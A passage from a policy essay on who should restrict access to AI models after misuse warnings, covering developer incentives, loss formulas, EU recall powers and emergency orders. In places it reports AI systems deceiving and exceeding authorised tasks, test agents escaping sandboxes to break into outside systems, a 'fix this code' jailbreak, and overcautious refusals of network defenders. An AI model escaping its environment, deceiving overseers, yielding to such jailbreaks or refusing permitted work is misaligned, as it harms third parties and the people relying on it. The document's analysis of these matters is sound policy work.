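Political pressure is a different problem from industry capture. A politician may push an agency to punish or spare a company out of loyalty or revenge, and rules that keep lobbyists away from officials don't help with this. Giving a president more control over an agency might even reduce the industry's influence while making political abuse easier.

Voters elect leaders partly to change how agencies use their powers, so political direction can be legitimate. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 92 SEC enforcement actions in the six months to March 2026, 59 percent below the average for the same half-year since fiscal 2018. The slowdown began under new leadership, though Brattle also points to low staffing and a long government shutdown. A new chair may reasonably prefer fewer cases. Choosing defendants by their politics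 would be an abuse, but a fall in the total can't show whether anyone did.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic raises that suspicion more directly. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about access, because Anthropic was trying to limit what a very powerful customer could do with its model. The government was both the customer that objected and the authority that could penalise the supplier.

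In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

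The security argument has some force, since an army can't safely depend on a tool that its supplier might alter in a crisis. But any developer that updates its own models could do the same. If the Pentagon didn't apply this reasoning to suppliers that accepted its terms, the California court's explanation becomes more persuasive.

The evidence of political motives in the Fable 5 dispute is weaker. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report in which an anonymous source said the administration viewed Katie Moussouris, Anthropic's outside reviewer, as a "radical Democrat". The source suggested that choosing her might have worsened tensions and contributed to the order.

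Her politics had no bearing on whether she was right. She reported that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but produced patches when the researchers told it to "fix this code", which government testers could check for themselves. If officials discounted her analysis because of her supposed party, they made a serious mistake. But the claim that they did comes from one unnamed person, and Amazon's warning had already given officials a reason to act, so the remark isn't enough to show that they would otherwise have left the models online.

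### What developers gain from doing too little or too much

A developer loses almost no revenue by banning one suspected attacker who pays a monthly subscription. Its conflict of interest is much stronger when the remedy is to disable a popular feature or withdraw a model. In January 2026, for example, xAI left image editing available to paying users.

A company can make the wrong choice without being unusually greedy. In an invented example, pausing a feature for a month would cost a company $30 million. Leaving it on carries a 5 percent chance of an attack that would do $2 billion of damage to other people and cost the company $200 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

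| | Expected loss if the feature stays on | Loss from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $10 million | $30 million |
| Other people | $100 million | Little, if they can use a substitute |

The company saves money by leaving the feature on, although pausing it would be much better for society as a whole. The company would have a financial reason to pause only if it expected an attack to cost it more than $600 million.

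Competition makes such a pause less attractive. *Who Can Say No* argues that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. That argument is about the pace of development, but it also applies to safeguards, since a company that refuses more requests may lose customers to one that refuses fewer. Large financial commitments also give a company a strong reason to keep its best models on sale. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

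Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. A company about to go public may want to delay bad news until after the sale, but a listing also makes concealment riskier because investors can sue over misleading statements. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

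Other incentives lead developers to restrict too much. An attack using a company's model can become a scandal, whereas few people hear about it when the model refuses to help a network defender. In an open letter that Kahn quotes, security professionals wrote that Fable 5's protections were "so aggressive as to be the source of humor in the cyber community". The protections may have come from fear of scandal or from honest caution about a new model, since both lead to the same refusals.

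A developer could also use safety as an excuse to turn away a competitor, as some drug manufacturers did. The motive alone doesn't show that a developer has done this. No such refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI has come to light, but neither company publishes the names of applicants it rejects.

### A shelved model and an understated risk

Commercial pressure does not always prevail over safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

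This is evidence that a developer's own staff can stop a valuable product. It is less informative about misuse, because customers don't want a model that deceives them either, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly aligned with its safety standards. The sacrifice was also limited, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that worked well for every paying customer but endangered people who had never used it.

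Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, are also mixed evidence. METR concluded in a November 2026 review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was accelerating. The error was convenient for Anthropic, because its safety policy attaches consequences to faster progress. But by the standard Carpenter and Moss apply to agencies, a convenient error doesn't prove intent. Anthropic had also given METR the internal data for a separate assessment of the acceleration, and a company determined to hide the acceleration is unlikely to have done that.

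In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Outsiders can't check most of the best evidence for METR's conclusion.

### Which remedies work against which fault

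| Remedy | Against an agency | Against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can overturn unlawful or retaliatory orders | Victims can sue, usually after the harm |
| Elections | Voters can replace the politicians in charge | Work only through new laws |
| Publication | Exposes weak reasons and unequal treatment | Exposes the same, if the company publishes enough |
| Competition | Weak, since users can't choose another regulator | Helps users whom one company wrongly refuses |
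| Whistleblowers | Can reveal private pressure on officials | Can reveal warnings that managers overruled |
| Outside audit | Inspectors general can obtain internal records | Evaluators see what the company or the law allows |

Courts offer the strongest protection against political retaliation, because judges can examine an agency's motives and overturn its order, but they are too slow to help much in an emergency. The department lifted its controls on Fable 5 a week after an American customer sued. The supply-chain cases show that a company can win in one court and still be under a similar designation that another court upheld.

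Elections are a poor way to correct a single access decision. Stigler explains that asking everyone to vote on each rule would be far too expensive, so voters give their representatives wide discretion and judge them on their overall record. Companies can also spend money to influence elections. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

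Competition between developers helps with excessive restriction but makes insufficient restriction worse. A defender whom Anthropic wrongly rejects can apply to OpenAI, but so can an attacker whom Anthropic rightly bans. Regulators can face the same problem when companies choose where to operate. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that picked their markets or legal form to get the least rigorous supervisor.

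Publishing how decisions were made could settle some disputes about motive. *Who Can Say No* proposes that companies record each major decision before acting on it, including who made it and who objected. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. Such a record would have shown whether executives overruled OpenAI's investigators before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Agencies could keep one too, and accounts of the Fable 5 dispute might then have relied on fewer anonymous sources. A company can start without waiting for its rivals because it need not reveal how its models work.

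Whistleblowers matter most where no such record exists. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A public resignation can draw attention to a general danger, but it's a poor way to challenge a decision about one user, because the main evidence may be that user's private conversations. Somebody with authority also has to follow up the complaint, which the SEC failed to do with the warnings about Madoff.

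Outside auditors can examine such private evidence without publishing it. In the same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Evaluators with that access could check a sample of bans, refusals and decisions not to call the police, but they couldn't overrule the company. *Who Can Say No* therefore proposes a supervisor who has the authority to stop a deployment and is neither paid by the company nor answerable to it. If that supervisor were a public official, they would also need protection from politicians who wanted to use the same authority against a company they disliked.

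## Who acts first, who reviews, and what mistakes cost

The table shows when restrictions started and ended in several of the earlier cases, because a delay gives misuse more time to do harm and a mistaken restriction does harm until it is lifted. A dash means that there was no restriction to lift, or that none is known to have been lifted.

| Case | Who restricted access | Time to act | Time to lift the restriction |
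|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden move in one share's price | Stock exchanges | Up to 15 seconds | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Hospital COVID-19 tests, 2020 | US health secretary and FDA | Same day | 25 days |
| Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, through Anthropic | About a day | 18 days |
| Claude hacking campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Up to 10 days | – |
| Grok images, 2026 | xAI | About 2 weeks | – |
| Grok images, 2026 | Ofcom | No restriction after 286 days | – |
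| Phenformin, 1977 | US health secretary | 94 days | – |
| Bromazolam, 2024–2026 | DEA | 21 months | – |

Speed varies at least as much among regulators and among developers as it does between the two groups. The Commerce Department took a day, while the DEA took 21 months. xAI took longer than Anthropic, even though xAI's restriction was much simpler.

The fast institutions mostly restricted first and established the facts later, whereas Ofcom and the DEA gathered evidence first. But restricting first can keep useful tools from people, as the rule on COVID-19 tests and the Fable 5 order both did for more than two weeks. Only the exchanges were quick both to impose restrictions and to lift them, because they pause trading at a price limit fixed in advance.

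There is much less evidence about how fast institutions correct their mistakes. Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses, but not how long those users waited. The table also leaves out mistaken decisions not to act. OpenAI initially decided not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, then told them about eight months later, after the attack.

### Adding up delay, misses and false alarms

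A fast institution that overlooks most attackers may do less good than a slow one that finds them. A simple formula combines speed with both kinds of error:

Expected loss = p[(1 − b)hd + bhT] + (1 − p)acr

The expected loss is the average loss over many suspicions of the same kind. The term that begins with p covers real dangers, where the harm continues for d days until the institution acts, or for T days if it misses the danger. The term that begins with (1 − p) covers mistaken suspicions, where the institution sometimes blocks a harmless user for r days.

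| Symbol | Meaning | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is real | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| h | Harm per day from a real danger | 10 | 10 |
| T | Days the harm lasts if missed | 60 | 60 |
| c | Cost per day of a wrongful block | 1 | 1 |
| d | Days to act | 0.5 | 10 |
| b | Miss rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a | False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| r | Days to reverse a wrongful block | 3 | 18 |

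These numbers are invented, though the agency's 18 days match the length of the Fable 5 order. In this example, the developer acts within half a day and misses one real danger in five, while the agency takes ten days and misses one in ten.

| Source of loss | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before acting on a real danger | 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 9 |
| Harm from missed dangers | 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 × 60 = 12 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 × 60 = 6 |
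| Wrongful blocks | 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 18 = 1.6 |
| Total | 12.5 | 16.6 |

The developer does better, but almost all of its loss comes from misses. Acting instantly would reduce its loss by only 0.4, while halving its miss rate would reduce it by about 6. The agency loses more through delay than through misses. It would do better than the developer if it acted in under about five and a half days, or if the developer missed more than about 27 percent of real dangers. No developer publishes its miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether a real company is above or below 27 percent.

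By the same numbers, a developer that catches an attacker it would otherwise have missed prevents 59.5 days of harm, or a loss of 595. A wrongful block counts as a loss of 3, so the developer could accept about 198 extra false alarms for each extra attacker it catches. The agency could accept about 28, because it acts later and takes longer to reverse a block.

In the earlier example of a hacking classifier, a lower threshold produced 760 extra false alarms for each extra catch. On the present numbers, that would be far too many if each false alarm shut a user out for three days, but it would be worthwhile if the developer restored access within about 19 hours. A company that reverses its mistakes quickly can therefore use a lower threshold.

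### Adding a second reviewer

The developer and the agency could also work on the same suspicion. The next table uses the same invented values and counts the agency's ten days from the first sign of danger.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 12.5 |
| Agency alone | 16.6 |
| Agency independently reviews whatever the developer leaves open | 5.1 |
| Agency does the same but misses everything the developer missed | 14.1 |
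| Nobody is blocked until both agree | 24.1 |

The 5.1 total includes harm from real dangers and from false alarms. The developer catches 80 percent of real dangers, after harm of 5. The agency catches nine in ten of the rest, after harm of 100, and the dangers both miss cause harm of 600. The average harm from a real danger is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 600) = 34, and multiplying by the 0.1 chance that the danger is real gives 3.4. When the danger isn't real, both the developer and the agency can raise false alarms, which add 0.9 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 18) = 1.7.

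If the agency misses the same dangers as the developer, it catches nobody new but still blocks some harmless users. The loss is then 14.1, which is higher than if the developer acted alone. The agency doesn't need to be completely independent, though. Its review reduces the loss if it catches more than about 15 percent of the dangers the developer missed.

An agency that reads only the developer's summary of a case will probably repeat the developer's mistakes. It is more likely to notice what the developer missed if it also has complaints from victims, police records or a report from another AI company. This is a stronger reason for giving agencies their own sources than for making them redo the developer's work.

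Requiring both institutions to agree before either acts gives the worst result in the table. It nearly eliminates wrongful blocks, but the attacker keeps access for ten days even when both recognise the danger, and escapes if either misses it.

The case for a second reviewer is weaker for large restrictions. If the harm from a wrongful block is more than about 5.8 a day instead of 1, the developer alone does better than the developer and agency together, because the agency takes 18 days to correct its mistakes. Closing one user's account might do far less harm than that, while withdrawing a model used by hospitals and network defenders could do far more.

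### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a constant rate of harm, which suits a long fraud better than a fast break-in. Suppose a missed attack does the same total harm of 600, but all within the first two days. The developer's loss rises to about 24 and the agency's to about 62, because an agency that acts on day ten prevents nothing. Adding the agency's review would then be slightly worse than leaving the response to the developer alone. The 2025 hacking campaign could do its damage within hours, so later review would mainly have helped protect the next victim.

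The formula also favors the agency by assuming that both institutions learn of the danger at the same time. Incident-reporting deadlines often give a developer several days before it must tell anyone. But the formula favors the developer in treating its miss rate as a fixed technical fact, since a company may look less carefully when the suspicious customer or feature earns it a lot of money.

The formula treats a loss the same regardless of who suffers it. A company bears part of the loss from a wrongful block through lost revenue, while strangers bear most of the loss from an attack. An average can hide a small chance of something irreversible, and many people would accept a worse average to avoid that chance. The formula also assumes that a block ends the harm, but a banned attacker may continue with another company's model.

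### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act leaves the first response to the developer and lets the European Commission intervene later. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

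Christoph describes these powers as a sequence that runs from demanding documents to evaluation to requesting changes. Before requesting changes, the Commission's AI Office may hold formal talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. This division of work is sensible because the developer, which knows the model best, designs the fix and faces penalties if it later abandons the fix to win back customers.

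The European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern." Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing or recalling a model; the step need only be necessary and appropriate. A developer would probably still challenge a recall that wasn't based on an evaluation.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026, sets more detailed rules. It allows the Commission to demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This prevents the company from seeing the tests and secretly preparing its model for them, so the evaluators are more likely to find things that the company missed.

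Where there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the same rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and keep a model off the market on a provisional finding that the developer broke the Act. But a developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission could therefore stop a model first and argue about the penalty later, much as the US health secretary did with phenformin.

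So far the Commission has moved cautiously. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

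The incidents were break-ins by AI agents that the companies were testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. The Commission's independent scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

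By 24 November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The letter urged the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. After 114 days, the Commission's publicly known actions had not gone beyond requesting information.

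Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument is much weaker for misuse by customers, because they are using a model that the developer has already released.

A more serious objection is that the AI Office is too small to respond quickly. According to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, fewer than a third of its staff work on AI safety. Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate the strongest models and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

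The new rules reduce this problem a little. The Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts and call on them without a fresh selection, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer within the previous year, which protects independence but rules out some of the few people with the right experience. The Commission could also use its interim power to stop a model before a full evaluation, but it has not yet done so, and it is unclear whether an urgent decision would take days or months.

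### A common scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was harder to settle because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic restored the model, it proposed a common scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Two of the scale's four criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon attackers could use the technique.

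| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It helps with many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

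Amazon's method would probably have received mixed scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, the capability gain was low. The method may have scored higher on ease of use because, according to Moussouris, a plain request to "fix this code" was enough. Discoverability is harder to judge because Amazon found the method quickly, but its researchers are specialists.

The June outline didn't explain how to combine the four scores, and the method could change the result. In an invented example, jailbreak A lets experts do something that no other tool can, but it is hard to find and use. It scores 5, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. Jailbreak B is famous and easy but gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so it scores 1, 1, 5 and 5. Adding the scores ranks B as more serious, by 12 to 11, while multiplying them ranks A as more serious, by 30 to 25. A developer choosing whether to withdraw a model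 should worry more about A, because blocking B would barely inconvenience an attacker.

Anthropic planned to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak already being used to cripple a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Confirmation could still take days, and a company that disliked the likely finding could take longer. A deadline counted from the first credible report would limit that delay.

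The main objection is that the companies writing the scale would lose money from a high score. Amazon's involvement offers some reassurance because it reported the flaw in Fable 5, but Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. The companies in Glasswing share an interest in keeping Anthropic's models available, so they may prefer a scale that rarely calls for a shutdown.

A common scale could still be useful if a government tester applied it separately. Suppose Anthropic gave Amazon's method a 1 for capability gain and CAISI gave it a 4. They would then know they disagreed about what weaker models can do, and could test those models on harder targets. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing, which would make this possible. The promise is voluntary, and the scale doesn't settle who decides if the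 scores remain far apart.

### Private regulators under a public licence

Ball proposes that private organisations do more of the reviewing. A legislature would create a public commission to license several private regulators, and AI developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

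A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm, when someone else caused the harm by misusing its model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke the standards, and the public commission could withdraw the regulator's licence.

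Competition between regulators might make them lenient, because developers would prefer an undemanding one. Under Ball's proposal, if a developer with a careless regulator causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and all the developers under that regulator lose their protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

Ball accepts that this penalty is blunt. It might be too blunt to use, since a commission may hesitate to expose several innocent companies to lawsuits over one bad audit. Smaller penalties, such as fines on the regulator or a temporary ban on certifying new models, would be more believable. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a regulator's staff come from the AI industry and requiring them to sell their shares in AI companies, since most people with the necessary skills will have worked for a developer.

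A stronger objection is that victims would lose much of their power to sue before anyone knew whether the new regulators worked. In the earlier invented example, a company expected to lose $10 million by leaving a risky feature on and $30 million by pausing it. If $120 million of the $200 million that an attack would cost the company came from lawsuits, legal protection would cut the expected loss from leaving the feature on to $4 million, giving the company even less reason to pause it. Lawsuits can also reveal internal records, as those over Tumbler Ridge may do.

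Ball replies that courts are a poor place to set rules for misuse of a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, similar injuries can lead to very different awards, and Ball estimates that victims receive only about half of the money from such lawsuits. The protection could also be narrower. It might cover only damage below $500 million, or courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. The second version would preserve more of the pressure to act on a warning and more of the victims' access to evidence.

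The plan would still need a capable public office. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, like private governance but point out that somebody in government has to judge which private regulators deserve a licence. That office needs staff who can recognise a poor safety test, or it could license a regulator that relies on one.

Annual audits would do little during an attack, so a private regulator would influence access decisions mostly through standards set beforehand. It could require developers to review serious alerts within a day, reverse mistaken bans within three days, and keep a record of both. Its auditors could then measure the delays and errors that developers don't publish. A regulator in this role would work more like FINRA than like an agency that approves drugs.

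### Emergency orders that expire

None of these arrangements gives a government a quick and limited way to intervene when a developer refuses to act. The Fable 5 order was quick, but it had no published reasons, no end date and no prompt appeal. The Commission's interim power has a clearer legal basis, but the provision creating it also sets no expiry date.

A better emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless officials persuaded an independent reviewer to extend it. Officials would have to name the capability they wanted to restrict, publish their reasons, and explain why a smaller restriction wouldn't be enough. The developer and its affected customers could challenge the order with the reviewer during those 72 hours. Because officials would carry the burden of proof, a delay would end the restriction.

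Some of the evidence might be secret. *Who Can Say No* proposes that a company decision-maker may withhold details only for a stated reason and a stated period, and may never hide that the record exists. The same rule would suit government orders. The reviewer would see everything. The public might learn only that officials feared misuse by a foreign intelligence service, but that would be more than the Commerce Department published with its order.

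A time limit greatly reduces the harm from a mistake. In the earlier comparison, a second reviewer was worth having only if a wrongful block caused harm of less than about 5.8 a day, because the agency took 18 days to reverse one. If it took three days, the threshold would rise to about 35 a day, and officials could usefully review much larger restrictions.

An emergency order can also expire while the threat is still real. In another invented example, emergency orders are right half the time. A wrongful order does 50 units of harm a day, so ending it after 3 days instead of 18 prevents 750. If officials fail to justify a sound order in time, the danger does 100 units of harm a day for another 47 days, or 4,700. The deadline is worthwhile if officials would miss it for fewer than about 16 percent of sound orders. Competent officials with a reviewer on call could probably meet that standard,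 but an agency that needs a week to find an expert could not.

The reviewer therefore has to exist before the emergency. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, a paper by Toh and Jain on long-term access rules, describes a similar choice. Developers can sort models into access levels quickly, but nobody verifies their work, while regulators have authority but act slowly and imprecisely. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the levels. The same institute could keep a few people ready to review an emergency order. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in a crisis.

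Officials and developers should also practise stopping AI systems. *Who Can Say No* treats the power to stop a system as unproven until it is tested, and asks organisations to exercise it under independent observation. A drill before June 2026 would have shown that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and the company and the government could then have prepared a narrower restriction.

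Critics fear that a government would use such a power against companies it dislikes. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. They also recognise that a real emergency might require the same kind of swift action.

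This objection is strong against a law that adds to the powers American officials already have, but weaker against one that replaces those powers for this purpose. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline under existing law, so refusing to create a limited emergency order would leave a less limited power in place. But if Congress created the new order and left the old powers untouched, officials who expected a reviewer to rule against them could send another export-control letter instead.

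The law would also have to prevent officials from renewing an order indefinitely under a new name. It could forbid a second order based on the same facts and let a court award compensation when officials had no reasonable basis for the first. Compensation shouldn't depend only on whether the danger turned out to be real, because officials who expected to pay for every honest mistake might wait too long to act.
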